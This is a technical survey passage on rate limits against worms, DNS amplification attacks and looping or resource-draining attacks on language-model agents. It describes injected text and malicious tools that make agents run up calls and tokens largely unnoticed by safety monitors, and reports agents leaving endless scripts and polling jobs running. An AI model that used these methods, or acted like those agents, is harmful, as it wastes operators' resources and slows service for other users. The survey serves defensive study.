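In *A Multi-Resolution Approach for Worm Detection and Containment*, Sekar, Xie and colleagues combine limits over several time windows, because a long window is slow to catch a fast worm and a short one misses a slow worm. An operator might similarly pair a fast token bucket with a slow one. They studied 1,133 machines in a university department and found that the number of different addresses a machine contacts grows more slowly than the length of the window. An ordinary machine may contact many new addresses within a few seconds, but it doesn't keep up that rate, and it often returns to the same addresses.

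To catch a worm that tries one new address every ten seconds, an alarm with a 20-second window must trigger at about two addresses, which healthy machines often reach. With a 500-second window, the threshold can be 50, which few healthy machines reach. But if the operator used only that longer window and threshold, a worm making five attempts a second would get through 50 attempts before the alarm, and the operator may want to stop it sooner. Sekar and colleagues therefore use an optimisation program to assign each worm speed to a window, weighing the damage before detection against the number of false alarms.

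On one day of test traffic, a single 20-second window raised an average of 3.37 alarms every ten seconds, a 200-second window raised 0.17, and the combination raised 0.04. All three could detect the same range of worm speeds. The combination still raised nearly 350 alarms a day for 1,133 machines, but more than 65% of those alarms came from fewer than 2% of the machines, so an administrator would have fewer cases to investigate than alarms. Sekar and colleagues couldn't check how many of the alarms were false because the traffic was anonymous.

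They also simulated an outbreak among 100,000 machines, of which 5% were vulnerable. The worm chose from twice as many addresses as there were machines, so each attempt had a 2.5% chance of success at the start. An administrator disconnected each infected machine between 60 and 500 seconds after the alarm. Until then, a limiter could restrict how many new addresses the machine contacted, while connections to addresses that it had already contacted since the alarm remained free. With a worm that made one attempt every two seconds, the results after 1,000 seconds were:

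| Defence | Share of vulnerable machines infected |
|---|---|
| Disconnection alone | about 60% |
| Disconnection and a limit over 20 seconds | about 30% |
| Disconnection and limits over several windows | 10% |

Disconnection alone failed because an infected machine stayed online for an average of 280 seconds after the alarm, long enough for 140 attempts. In the spread model, those attempts lead to 3.5 new infections at a 2.5% success rate, not counting any from before the alarm. To bring the number below 1, the defence would have to limit each machine to fewer than 40 attempts in total. The limits in the simulation were set so that each version would disrupt 0.5% of normal activity, which makes the comparison fair. However, the simulated machines all had the same defence, and the worm did not adapt to it.

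### When only some machines have the limit

Sellke and colleagues' caution about universal deployment follows from the spread model. Suppose a share *f* of the machines is limited to one new contact a minute, while the rest make five. With *p* = 0.02 and half an hour to detection, an infected machine infects 0.6*f* + 3(1 − *f*) others on average. That number falls below 1 only when more than five sixths of the machines have the limit.

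The requirement is much stricter for a fast worm. At 200 attempts a second, a machine without the limit makes 360,000 attempts in half an hour and could infect 7,200 others, if there are that many. In a very large network, the outbreak would die out only if fewer than about one machine in 18,000 lacked the limit.

Installing the throttle on only some machines still slows the worm. If throttled machines send almost nothing, the worm's growth rate falls in proportion to their number, so its doubling time is twice as long when half the machines are throttled and four times as long when three quarters are. The 16-machine test agrees fairly well with this at 75%, where the worm took more than 70 minutes to spread as far as it had in 20 minutes without the throttle. The result at 50% does not agree, probably because growth rates mean little in a network that small.

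A limiter on a central router can slow a worm far more than limiters on a few scattered machines. If it keeps a separate count for each sender, it has about the same effect as a limiter on every machine whose traffic it carries. Twycross and Williamson's throttle can work this way because it keeps a separate list and queue for each sending address. Sellke and colleagues suggest that a router at the edge of a network could also apply one combined limit to all the machines behind it, though this gives less precise control. A router can't limit traffic that doesn't pass through it, so a worm could still spread freely among machines on the same local network. The equivalent for agents is a gateway that carries all their calls.

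An operator who can't protect every machine could try to protect those with the most connections. Balthrop and colleagues tested this idea on data from real networks. In a network formed by e-mail address books at a university, the operator would have to protect roughly the best-connected 10% of users to prevent an epidemic. In a network of people in a company department who had recently exchanged e-mails, it would have to protect 87%. Where any machine can contact any other, no machine is especially well connected. Balthrop and colleagues prefer throttling because it works whatever the structure of the network, and because a virus writer could get around selective protection by changing how the virus finds its targets.

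### New-contact limits against per-pair ceilings

The virus throttle puts no limit on traffic to the five recent targets. This works against worms, which gain nothing from contacting the same victim repeatedly, but it leaves those targets open to a flood. A per-pair ceiling stops the flood but doesn't stop a worm from spreading to new targets.

Take the compromised agent that can send 200 requests a second and goes undetected for ten minutes. It can spend its requests either on flooding the shared service or on contacting other agents once each. Suppose that one agent in 50 accepts its instructions, that there are enough agents to contact, and that the new-contact limit is one a second with no full stop:

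| Limit | Requests to the shared service, if it floods | Strangers contacted, if it spreads | Agents compromised directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 120,000 | 120,000 | 2,400 |
| Per-pair ceiling | 2,410 | 120,000 | 2,400 |
| New-contact limit | 120,000 | about 600 | about 12 |
| Both | 2,410 | about 600 | about 12 |

An operator worried about both harms therefore needs both limits. A per-caller ceiling of 10 requests a second with a burst of 20 is a partial substitute, but the agent could still contact 6,020 strangers and compromise about 120 of them.

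Even the 12 compromised agents in the last row are too many to end the outbreak, since each could compromise 12 more. For each agent to compromise fewer than one other at this detection time, the limit would have to be stricter than one new contact every 12 seconds. Each new agent would also have its own per-pair allowance at the shared service. Together, the original agent and its 12 helpers could send the service 52 requests a second, just above its capacity, so a weak new-contact limit can allow an overload even when the per-pair ceiling is sound.

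### Where agents differ from office computers

Balthrop and colleagues suggest that rate limits could help against any attack or cascading failure that moves faster than people can respond, provided that normal traffic differs significantly from the epidemic's traffic. The worm experiments met this condition. Traffic between agents may meet it less often, and instructions that language-model agents pass to one another may spread in ways the throttle was not designed to catch.

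The throttle relies on the assumption that healthy machines rarely contact many new targets. This assumption is reasonable for an agent that sends invoices to the same three services every day, but not for one that compares prices or searches the web. Suppose a travel agent asks 40 hotels for a quote at once. If its list of recent targets is empty, the throttle lets 5 requests through and releases the rest over the next 35 seconds. If it asks 150 hotels, the queue exceeds 100 requests and the throttle shuts the agent down, although it has done nothing wrong. A longer list of recent targets would not help, because the agent may never contact most of those hotels again.

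The operator could exempt targets that the agent has good reason to contact. In *Empirical Analysis of Rate Limiting Mechanisms*, Wong, Bielski and colleagues (2005) compared several limiting schemes on real traffic and recorded attacks from a sizable network. They found substantially lower error rates when the limit relied on the domain name system, which translates names such as example.com into numerical addresses. Ordinary programs usually look up a name before they connect, whereas a worm that guesses addresses at random has no name to look up. But a compromised agent can look up names like any other agent, or take its victims from a public directory. For agents, a more useful sign of a legitimate contact might be whether the user's task or an approved directory led to it, though an attacker who controls the task can influence that too.

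The throttle also relies on an outbreak having to make attempts quickly. Internet worms had to make many attempts because most random addresses led nowhere. An agent that picks targets from a directory reaches a working agent nearly every time, so its chance of success depends only on what share of them accept its instructions. If one in 50 does, *p* is about 240 times as high as it was for Code Red. At one new contact a second, which the throttle allows, the agent outbreak would double every 35 seconds, compared with every 2.3 hours for Code Red.

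The worm could spread even at a language model's ordinary pace. On Zheng and colleagues' platform, the median interval between tool-loop calls was 8.3 seconds. An agent that contacted a new stranger at that interval would make about 217 new contacts in half an hour and compromise four other agents, without any of its requests entering the throttle's queue. A total budget of fewer than 50 new contacts between checks would stop this outbreak. But at least 3% of the machines at the Berkeley laboratory contacted 100 or more addresses in a month, so a budget of 50 a month would interrupt some legitimate callers even among ordinary computers.

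New-contact limits do little when a compromise spreads between agents that already work together. An agent with 20 regular partners, each with a 10% chance of accepting its instructions, would compromise two of them on average without contacting any new agents. The throttle, which lists only five recent targets, would delay some of these contacts, but a limit that treated all regular partners as known would delay none. E-mail viruses spread through address books for much the same reason. To end such an outbreak, the operator has to reduce the chance that an agent accepts a partner's instructions, or detect the compromise before the agent has contacted many of its partners.

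Counting new targets also requires a reliable way to tell them apart. The virus throttle identifies a target by its network address. If a platform hosts 1,000 agents behind one address, a compromised agent could contact all of them while the throttle counts only one new target. The throttle could also count a single service as many targets if it runs on many addresses. A new-contact limit between agents therefore has to count agents by their own identities, so the limiter must be able to identify the final recipient of each message, not just the platform that receives it.

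## Evidence from the domain name system

A user's device finds the numerical address for a name such as example.com by asking a resolver, a server in the domain name system (DNS) that finds answers for many users, such as all the customers of an internet provider. The resolver queries a chain of name servers, which hold the records. A root server refers it to the servers for .com, and the .com servers refer it to the servers for example.com, which return the address. The resolver stores the answer for a while in case another user asks. No person approves any of these requests, so DNS offers decades of experience with request ceilings between automatic services, including under attack. A resolver is also much like an agent gateway, because it sends many users' requests to name servers as a single caller.

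### The limits that DNS operators use

Most DNS limits correspond to ceilings described earlier, but several of them count replies or open requests instead of requests per second. BIND, a widely used DNS server program, has all of these:

| DNS limit | What it counts | Closest equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Response rate limiting | replies from a server to one block of client addresses | per-pair ceiling, kept by the target |
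| fetches-per-server | a resolver's open queries to one name server | per-pair ceiling on simultaneous requests, kept by the caller |
| fetches-per-zone | a resolver's open queries about one domain | the same, with all the domain's servers as one target |
| recursive-clients | all the requests that a resolver is still working on | per-target ceiling on simultaneous requests |
| Cap on outgoing queries | queries that a resolver sends to answer one question | total budget |

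Response rate limiting counts replies because DNS attackers often forge the sender's address. They send small queries in a victim's name, and the server sends its much larger answers to the victim. *Stalloris* (Hlavacek, Jeitner and colleagues, 2022) explains that servers typically keep a token bucket for each client address or block of addresses. When the bucket is empty, the server drops replies or sends an empty one that tells the client to reconnect over TCP. Opening a TCP connection requires an exchange of messages in both directions, which an honest client can complete but an attacker with a forged address can't.

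Operators also set the two values of the bucket separately. Knot Resolver, another DNS program, has an "instant limit" and a "rate limit", which work like the burst allowance and the refill rate. DNS4EU's *Updates in Knot Resolver 6* recommends basing the instant limit on clients' normal behavior and the rate limit on the server's capacity.

Adoption of rate limiting was slow at first. For *The Best Bang for the Byte*, published in 2017, researchers sent 30 queries in quick succession to each of about a million name servers. Only 10.23% of the servers limited their replies.

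### One question, a thousand packets

A resolver with an empty cache needs, in theory, three rounds of query and reply to find an address, but *NXNSAttack* (Afek, Bremler-Barr and Shafir, 2020) reports 54 packets for microsoft.com and 388 for twitter.com. Much of the extra traffic came from referrals, which list several name servers, often without their addresses. To have spare servers ready, BIND immediately looked up every missing address, so a referral to 30 servers without addresses started 30 new lookups.

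An attacker who runs a name server can exploit this by returning long referrals to servers that don't exist. Afek and colleagues measured three variants of the attack on a BIND resolver and compared them with an older attack, in which hijacked devices simply ask for names that don't exist:

| Attack | Main victim | Amplification in packets | Amplification in bytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older attack | a domain's name server | 2 | 2.6 |
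| NXNSAttack | the resolver | 1,621 | 163 |
| NXNSAttack | a domain's name server | 75 | 21 |
| NXNSAttack | a root server or the servers for .com | 1,071 | 99 |

A ceiling on each user's queries gives little protection against such amplification factors. With a ceiling of 4 queries a second, one user could still cause about 6,500 packets a second at the resolver.

Afek and colleagues propose MaxFetch(*k*), which limits the fan-out instead. For each client question, the resolver looks up at most *k* of the missing addresses and leaves the rest for later questions. In tests with real queries and *k* = 1, the resolver was as fast as before and handled as many queries, because most of the lookups it postponed were precautions that the current question didn't need. Several DNS vendors and public resolvers changed their software after the researchers warned them. Agents could follow a similar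 rule. If an untrusted agent recommends 30 others for a task, the agent that receives the list could contact one or two first and the rest only if those fail.

### Caps that leave work uncounted

Later attacks found other ways to make resolvers work, and developers answered most of them with another cap. Xu, Duan and colleagues, in *Demystifying Resolver Work*, examined how much work one question can still cause with all the caps in place. They described a lookup as a series of stages, gave each move between stages a cost, and searched for the most expensive path that the caps allow. They then built name servers that could lead real resolvers along that path. An exchange here is one query to a name server and its reply:

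| Resolver program | Cap on outgoing queries | Calculated maximum of exchanges | Exchanges measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIND | 384 | 1,536 | 1,459 |
| Unbound | 128 | 512 | 493 |
| PowerDNS | 50 | 96 | 80 |

For BIND and Unbound, the calculated maximum is exactly four times the cap, probably because neither program counts retries over TCP or the extra queries needed to check digital signatures. PowerDNS counts both, and its calculated maximum is much closer to its cap.

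Xu and colleagues found that 30 such questions a second were more than enough to exhaust the resolvers. In the running example, eight compromised callers could together send 32 a second without exceeding their per-pair ceilings of 4 or the service's per-target ceiling of 40.

Resources other than lookups also need limits. *A Flushing Attack on the DNS Cache* (Afek, Bremler-Barr and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack on the resolver's store of answers, which the caps on lookups had left unprotected.

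Some of the same researchers set out the general problem in a draft for the internet's standards body. Duan, Xu and Perrig (2026), in *DNS Work Amplification*, argue that response rate limiting isn't sufficient by itself, because an attacker can overload a resolver without forging any address. They say that operators also need explicit budgets for the work behind each question, rules for what counts towards them, and procedures for unusual traffic. The original DNS specifications already told designers to bound this work, but according to Duan and colleagues they left four things open:

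- which actions count towards the budget, such as retries and signature checks
- whether the count starts again partway through, for example when one name turns out to be an alias for another
- whether several separate limits add up to a safe total
- which default values are safe.

The draft, dated July 2026, is a work in progress and leaves operating advice to a companion document. Its four questions also apply to agents' total budgets. Suppose a task has a budget of 400 tool calls, and the agent hands parts of it to three helpers. If each helper starts with a new budget of 400, the agent and its helpers can make 1,600 calls in total. If the software also leaves retries out of the count and allows up to three attempts per call, the total can reach 4,800. However, a stricter budget runs out sooner, and Duan and colleagues note that exhausted budgets can cause errors for honest clients.

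### Answers that arrive all at once

Capping the rate of incoming requests doesn't cap the rate of outgoing replies. The DNSBomb attack exploits this. The attacker sends a resolver queries in a victim's name over several seconds, while a name server the attacker controls holds back the answers. When that server responds, the resolver sends all the waiting replies to the victim together. IETF's *DNS Resolver Resilience* (2026), another draft, explains that the attack relies on unclear rules for what a resolver should do when one source sends many queries about a domain whose server is slow, rather than on any single flaw in the protocol.

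The Internet Systems Consortium (ISC), which develops BIND, tested variants of the attack on its own software. ISC's *Rate Limits in BIND 9 Effective vs. DNSBomb Vulnerability* concludes that BIND's existing limits contain the attack. By default, BIND works on at most 1,000 client requests at once and starts to drop the oldest when it reaches 900. It also lets at most 100 clients wait for the answer to the same question. If all 1,000 replies had the maximum size of 1,232 bytes, the burst would be about 1.2 megabytes. (ISC gives 12 megabytes, which doesn't match its own figures.) Sending 100,000 queries wouldn't produce a larger burst, because the new queries would push out the old ones. ISC has an interest in a favourable result, but the bound follows from the cap on open requests.

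The same thing can happen between agents. If a service accepts 40 requests a second and each needs an answer from another agent, that agent can make the service send 400 replies at once by stalling for ten seconds. A cap of 100 open requests would limit the burst to 100 replies.

ISC adds that the attack would be weaker in practice, because other clients normally occupy some of the 1,000 places. But an attacker who fills the list can push out legitimate requests from those clients if they take a long time.

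### Filtering attacks on real servers

Response rate limiting works against a few clients that send too many queries, but not against a large botnet (a group of hijacked computers) in which each member sends few. A root server can't solve this with one ceiling for all clients, as Rizvi, Mirkovic and colleagues explain in *Defending Root DNS Servers Against DDoS Using Layered Defenses*. Some honest resolvers send it a few queries a day and others send thousands a second, so a ceiling high enough for the busiest resolvers would let thousands of small attackers through.

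Their system therefore learns how each resolver normally behaves and, during an attack, blocks those that query more aggressively than usual. Other filters block unknown senders, frequently repeated questions, and packets that have travelled a different distance than is usual for the claimed sender. The system switches filters on only when the server is overloaded, and keeps checking which combination removes the most attack traffic with the least harm to legitimate queries.

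Rizvi and colleagues tested a system that combines filters, using recordings of ten real attacks on one root server over six years and an artificial attack that changed form. No single filter was best against every attack. The system settled on a combination of filters within three seconds and blocked at most 2% of legitimate traffic.

A 2% loss does less harm in DNS than it would between agents. A resolver that gets no reply from one of the 13 root server addresses can try another. If 2% of calls were refused at random, a 50-call agent task without retries would finish only 36% of the time. The loss may not be random, though, because most of these filters block whole senders. A few honest callers could lose all access while the others lose none.

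A smaller case from July 2026 involves an actual ceiling, but the only evidence is the operator's own account. The operator of dnsdoh.art, a public resolver, reports that attackers used it to send victims 2,257-byte answers to 71-byte queries, an amplification factor of 31.8. The queries carried 1,792 forged addresses, each averaging only about one query every eight seconds, so a ceiling per sender would hardly have affected them. Nearly all the queries asked for the same record, however, so the operator limited large answers about any one name to 5 a second across all senders. Above that limit, the resolver sent a 32-byte reply directing the client to retry over TCP.

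The operator says this cut the factor to 0.45 and harmed no honest client. But 0.45 is the ratio of 32 bytes to 71, so it describes only the shortened replies. About 1.8% of the attack queries still received full answers, which brings the overall factor to about 1.0, still a large improvement. A follow-up by dnsdoh.art describes an earlier failure that is also relevant to gateways. An inner component already limited the size of its answers, but each time it shortened one, the proxy in front of it fetched the full answer over TCP and sent that to the client.

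### How a ceiling becomes a weapon

The operator of dnsdoh.art chose not to block the forged addresses because they belonged to the victims. Blocking them would have cut the victims off from the resolver, which is also a denial of service. An attacker can cause the same harm deliberately by using up somebody else's request allowance.

Hlavacek and colleagues demonstrated an attack that uses rate limits against RPKI, a system of signed records that helps prevent networks from diverting each other's internet traffic. Networks announce which addresses they can deliver to, and others can check these announcements against the signed records. The checking software regularly fetches the records from public repositories, which it finds through DNS. The attacker sends a server forged requests that appear to come from the checking software or its resolver. These requests trigger the server's rate limit,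 so it ignores the genuine requests as well. Most stored records expire after 24 hours. If the software still can't fetch new ones, the network accepts announcements without this check.

The researchers studied 45 repository domains and their 124 name servers, using their own network as the victim. They found 47% of the repositories vulnerable to this form of the attack, and those repositories hold the records for 60% of the IPv4 addresses that RPKI protects. Of the 25 limits they list, eleven allow fewer than 100 full answers a second and fourteen allow between 1,137 and 1,309. Strict limits are the easiest to abuse, and against some repositories the attack needed only two or three packets.

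A refusal at a shared resolver, or at an exchange point where networks meet, can leave many networks unprotected. Hlavacek and colleagues found 2,699 checking systems, nearly 46% of which used Google's resolvers. Of 127 networks known to apply the checks, 93 depended entirely on checks made at exchange points.

The deeper weakness is that networks skip the check when they can't obtain the records. Refusing every unchecked announcement would be worse in some respects, since the same attack would then cut a network off from every destination whose records were in the blocked repository. The researchers mainly recommend hosting the repositories on more robust platforms. Agents face the same choice when a rate limit stops them from asking another service whether an action is permitted. It is usually safer to delay a payment, but a harmless search can probably go ahead.

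Forging a sender is harder between agents than in ordinary DNS, because most agents call each other over connections that start with a two-way handshake. An attacker would usually need a stolen credential to use up another agent's allowance. However, an attacker that shares a resolver or gateway with its victims can use up their allowance without forging a sender or stealing a credential.

### Many users behind one caller

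A name server that limits each resolver's request rate applies one per-pair ceiling to all of that resolver's users. If one user sends many queries whose answers the resolver hasn't stored, the resolver passes them on and uses up its allowance at that name server. The name server then refuses the other users' queries too, although it has capacity to spare. Researchers call this adversarial congestion, and report that an attacker can cut off a large group of users with few resources.

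*Lessons Learned from Two DDOS Attacks on Resolver Hosts* (Donin and Somers, 2025) describes a similar incident at Cisco, which runs resolvers for its customers. Attack traffic passed through the resolvers in one data centre, and the name server that received it began to drop requests from those resolvers. Cisco's resolvers can refer queries to one another, but the encryption of these referrals was misconfigured, which created another bottleneck under load.

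The running example shows how much depends on where someone tells the users apart. Suppose the 20 agents now reach an outside service through one gateway, and the service allows the gateway 40 requests a second. Nineteen agents send 1 request a second each, and a hijacked one sends 200:

| What the gateway does | Hijacked agent gets through | Each honest agent gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Forwards requests in order of arrival | 36.5 a second | 0.18 a second |
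| Uses fair queuing, with a queue for each agent | 21 a second | 1 a second |
| Limits each agent to 4 a second | 4 a second | 1 a second |

In the first row, the honest agents lose 82% of their requests to a flood that none of them sent. The outside service can't prevent this because all the requests carry the gateway's name. It may show no sign of a problem, since it never accepts more than 40 requests a second.

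The gateway also has to count the right requests. Suppose it is an orchestrator, an agent that splits up tasks, and each request from the hijacked agent leads to 81 calls to the outside service. One request every three seconds would then cause 27 calls a second. With the 19 from honest agents, that makes 46, above the allowance of 40. The hijacked agent would be sending requests at a third of the normal rate, far below its ceiling of 4. To stop it, the orchestrator has to count all 81 outgoing calls against the agent whose request caused them.

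### Fair queuing in practice

Researchers have tested fair queuing against adversarial congestion in a prototype for DNS servers. The prototype schedules messages so that each client has fair access to the channels between servers. It also detects unusual traffic and passes warnings between servers, which helps them limit the harm to innocent clients. It works alongside existing DNS software. In the tests, it effectively countered the attack and slowed the servers only slightly. These are laboratory results, but the problem closely resembles the one at an agent gateway. Fair queuing also doesn't require the operator to know which client is malicious.

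Fair queuing, however, can guarantee each sender only a share of capacity, which shrinks as the number of attackers grows. *NetFence* (2010), a proposed defence for internet links in general, guarantees each honest sender an amount on the order of *C*/(*G* + *B*) on a link of capacity *C* with *G* honest senders and *B* hostile ones. If a million hijacked computers attack a link that carries a million bits a second, each honest sender is guaranteed only about one bit a second. Fair queuing at a gateway therefore depends on limiting who can register.

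How quickly a method takes effect also matters. *NetFence* raises and lowers each sender's limit in steps, and may need 100 to 200 seconds to reach fair shares when a sender starts far from its fair share. Separate queues at a gateway suit short bursts better because they take effect as soon as the gateway serves them in turn.

Caching gives DNS some protection that agents mostly lack. A resolver can answer popular queries from its cache even when a name server refuses its requests, so at first only users with less common queries are affected. Requests between agents are often specific to one task, and a gateway can't reuse an old reply to a request to book a room or change a file. More of the legitimate traffic between agents therefore depends on the request allowance that an attacker can use up.

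If requests pass through two gateways, fair queuing at the second treats the first as one caller, so a flood that gets through the first gateway can use up the share that all its users have at the second. The first gateway could label each request with its original user, so that later services can keep separate queues. But those services would have to trust the gateway not to invent users, since each invented user would bring another share. A service that doesn't trust the gateway can keep one ceiling for the whole gateway and leave it to divide that allowance fairly among its users.

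## Experiments with language-model agents

Unlike worms and DNS resolvers, which run fixed programs, a language-model agent decides after each step whether to take another. An attacker who can influence that decision can waste the owner's money without sending a flood of requests. In 2026, researchers tested several ways of doing this, mostly with simulated tools. None of the tests described below limited requests per second, so the comparisons with the running example's ceilings are calculations from the reported results.

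### Two agents that kept answering each other

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave six agents e-mail accounts, a chat server and the ability to run commands on their own virtual machines. Twenty researchers then spent two weeks trying to make them misbehave. The looping tests used two of the agents, Ash and Flux, both built on the model Kimi K2.5.

The idea for the tests came from a false alarm. Two agents seemed to be answering each other endlessly, and their owner panicked and shut one of them down. It turned out that a person had been prompting them every few messages. The loop gain was probably below 1, so the exchange would have died out if that person had stopped. The researchers then tried to produce a real loop:

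| Attempt | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ash watches its files until they stop changing | Ash stopped after about three minutes |
| 2 | Ash watches a file that its own checks change | Ash started two background scripts that never end |
| 3 | Ash and Flux compare their recent projects | Flux mistook its own messages for those of a second copy of itself, but ended the exchange after about six minutes |
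| 4 | Ash and Flux respond to each other's messages | The exchange lasted at least nine days |

The nine-day exchange used about 60,000 model tokens. Even if every message had been a single token long, the agents would have averaged only 0.08 messages a second, a fiftieth of the per-pair ceiling of 4. At a more realistic 100 tokens a message, they would have exchanged 600 messages, one every 22 minutes. They can't have exceeded the ceiling in a short burst either, because each agent had to wait for the other's message before replying, and they would have had to write several replies a second.

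Ash and Flux began to design a protocol for coordinating agents. An observer could easily have taken this for an assigned project, so the content of the messages wouldn't have revealed the loop. Flux also scheduled a job to check indefinitely for new messages from Ash.

The scripts from the second attempt are even harder to contain with request ceilings because they sent no requests to other agents. They ran on Ash's own machine and monitored its files. When the researcher asked what would happen with ten such files, Ash correctly listed the problems, including wasted resources, but left both scripts running and offered to build a larger version.

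In a separate test, a researcher sent an agent e-mails with attachments of about 10 megabytes each, and the mail server stopped working after about ten of them. The example's burst allowance would let ten such messages through at once, so a limit on requests would not have prevented the failure, though a limit on bytes or a storage quota might have.

These are single trials, and Shapira and colleagues set out to show that such failures can happen, not to measure how often they do. They also cite wider evidence of loops, including Cemri and colleagues (2025), who found circular exchanges in seven multi-agent frameworks.

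### Few calls, but very long ones

A single question can use about as many model tokens as the nine-day exchange did if an attacker controls one of the agent's tools. In *Beyond Max Tokens*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) turned ordinary tool servers into malicious ones by changing only the text that the agent reads. The malicious server spreads one answer over several calls and gets the agent to write a long message in each. It then returns the same result as the original tool, so the user usually gets a correct answer and has little reason to complain.

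The researchers tested six models, including Llama 3.3, Mistral Large and GLM-4.5-Air, on 464 questions and 185 simulated tool servers. Each question needed only one tool. The ranges below cover the averages for the six models on two sets of questions:

| Measure | Ordinary server | Malicious server |
|---|---|---|
| Model tokens written per question | 87 to 1,298 | 57,255 to 90,298 |
| Tool calls per question | about 1 | about 6 |
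| Questions answered successfully | 84–100% | 76–96% |
| Peak use of the model server's working memory | usually under 1% | 35–74% |

Token use grew by a factor of 65 to 658 under attack. The factor was largest for Mistral Large, mainly because that model normally needed only 87 tokens on one set of questions. Under attack it wrote 57,255, the lowest attacked total of any model. The highest attacked total, 90,298, was only 95 times that model's normal use. The attacked totals are all similar because the researchers capped each reply at 16,384 tokens, and six replies of that length come to 98,304.

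A per-pair ceiling would not have limited this attack, since all six calls would fit within the burst allowance of ten even if the agent sent them at once. The attack may also lower the request rate, because a model writing 100 tokens a second would take more than two minutes to write a call with 13,000 tokens, but under three seconds to write a normal answer of 260 tokens.

A ceiling on simultaneous requests would be more useful. If one question arrives each minute and takes 2.6 seconds to answer, the model is almost always idle. If each question takes 818 seconds, as it would with the 81,830 tokens that Llama 3.3 wrote on average in one test, the model is answering about 14 at any time.

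Those long-running requests also slow down other callers. When Zhou and colleagues ran an ordinary workload alongside them on the same computer, its speed fell by about half on average and by 66% in the worst case. Total energy use rose by a factor of roughly 100 to 560. Operators set request ceilings to prevent this kind of harm to other callers, but the number of requests would look almost normal.

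Methods that look for suspicious content also rarely detected the attack. Safety models that reviewed the whole exchange flagged it less than 3% of the time, as did the agents' own models when asked to watch for suspicious behaviour. The text was harmless and looked to the agent like a normal part of using the tool.

The only limits the researchers tested were per-session budgets on tokens and tool calls. They report that the attack still succeeded against most models because it adjusted to use as much of the budget as it could. But by their definition an attack can succeed and still cost little, so this result doesn't mean the budgets failed. They also say that budgets limit the worst-case cost, which is the purpose of a ceiling.

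### More steps for the same task

An attacker who controls none of an agent's tools may still be able to place text where the agent will read it, such as on a web page. *LoopTrap* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studied text that makes an agent treat its task as unfinished. The attack works because the model that judges whether the task is complete also reads the attacker's text.

Researchers tested eight models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on 60 research and reasoning tasks with simulated tools. In a first study, ten fixed types of misleading text made tasks take, on average, 2.33 times the normal number of steps. Tasks with a clear right answer, such as mathematics, were less affected than open-ended ones, where an agent can nearly always find something more to check.

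LoopTrap, their automated version, first tests what kinds of instruction a model tends to follow, then writes text to suit the model and the task. It made tasks take 3.57 times as many steps on average, and 25 times as many in the most extreme case. Token use rose by a factor of 3.93, only slightly more than the number of steps, so each step cost about as much as before. In the malicious-server attack, however, each call cost at least ten times as much.

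The average factor of 3.57 describes the length of a task, not its speed, so it can't be compared with the running example's ceiling of 4 requests a second, which is four times the normal rate. Three models, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek-R1 and Grok 4, had average factors slightly above 4. An agent that normally sends one request a second for ten seconds would, on average, send one a second for 36 seconds, and in the extreme case for just over four minutes. No rate ceiling above normal use would stop it, because its request rate would stay the same throughout.

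A budget of four times the normal number of steps would stop the extreme case early, but it wouldn't affect the average one. The normal number is also hard to determine for a given task. On the platform Zheng and colleagues studied, the median task needed 2 calls, but 1% of those started by people needed more than 39. If the operator set a budget of 39 calls for everyone, an attacker could lengthen a typical task almost twentyfold. The average attack, which would turn 2 calls into about 7, would look like an ordinary task of moderate length.

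LoopTrap at least doubled the number of steps for 86% of the combinations of model and task, but it had up to 20 rounds to do so, with as many as three attempts in each. After a failure, it analyzed the record of the agent's actions. An outside attacker would normally need its own copy of a similar agent to learn this way. However, LoopTrap succeeded against 79% of the combinations within five rounds, so the attacker might not need many attempts.

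Xu and colleagues tested no defences. They limited their agents' request rates to avoid burdening the model providers, not as part of the experiment. They suggest that a separate program could check the agent's progress against objective criteria, so that the text the agent retrieves couldn't influence the check. This would suit tasks with a clear end point, which were already more resistant.

### Waiting for work that never finishes

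Some loops begin after the agent has finished its task. In *OverServe*, Yu, Mamo and colleagues (2026) studied business software whose customers pay a fixed subscription while the provider pays for each language-model call. A malicious customer adds a tool that reports whether some background work, such as updating a staff directory, has finished. The customer then gives the agent an ordinary task and asks it to confirm that the background work is complete. The tool's reports are always accurate, but if new updates keep arriving, the work is never complete and the agent keeps checking.

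The researchers tested four main models on selected tasks from nine agent benchmarks, plus one command-line task. Across the five benchmarks that most resembled office work, the number of calls rose by an average factor of 10.3, using a geometric mean to keep a few very large factors from dominating. Averages for individual models ranged from 4.07 for Claude Sonnet 5 to 19.3 for Qwen3.8. The largest increase in the study was in requests to simulated apps, which rose from 29 to about 2,722, a factor of 94.

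These amplification factors depend heavily on when the researchers stopped the runs. In one task, Qwen3.8 normally made 5 calls, but under attack it made 200 because the limit was 200 rounds. In a similar test with a limit of 40 rounds, it made 40. Several of the main results also compare the highest count under attack with the median count in normal runs, and many rest on only one to three runs. The results show that an agent can keep going until a budget runs out, but they are a poor guide to how many extra calls a typical attack would cause.

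### What kept the agent checking

A smaller experiment with Qwen3.8 is more informative because it changed one condition at a time. The agent had to create a chat channel and post a message in it, with a limit of 40 rounds. Each condition had three runs:

| Condition | Median calls | Status checks among them | How the runs ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary request, with the status tool available | 4 | 0 | normally |
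| Request to confirm, no new updates | 5 | 1 | normally |
| Request to confirm, ten updates and then no more | 37 | 33 | normally |
| Request to confirm, continuous updates | 40 | 36 | at the limit |
| Same, but the tool checks only updates that existed at the first check | 22 | 18 | normally |

Neither the tool nor the request was enough alone. The agent ignored the tool until the customer's request gave it a reason to use it, and without the tool the same request led to only 7 calls. The last row of the table points to a partial remedy, which is to have the tool define the work when the agent first asks, so that new updates can't keep adding to it.

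The experiment also gives a rough request rate. The ten updates arrived three seconds apart, and the software processed one every four seconds, so the work took about 40 to 50 seconds. The agent made 37 calls in that time, probably a little under one a second, which is below even the normal rate in the running example. If all 20 agents in that example fell into such a loop, they would send the shared service fewer than 20 requests a second, about the same as on an ordinary day, and neither the per-pair nor the per-target ceiling would refuse any requests.

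Longer waits between checks would remove most of the waste. If the agent waited one second before its second check and doubled the wait each time, it would have needed 7 checks instead of 33 and finished about 10 to 20 seconds later. With continuous updates, it would make 12 checks in 35 minutes. The software around the agent would have to enforce these waits, because the attacker supplies the tool and the model chooses when to call it.

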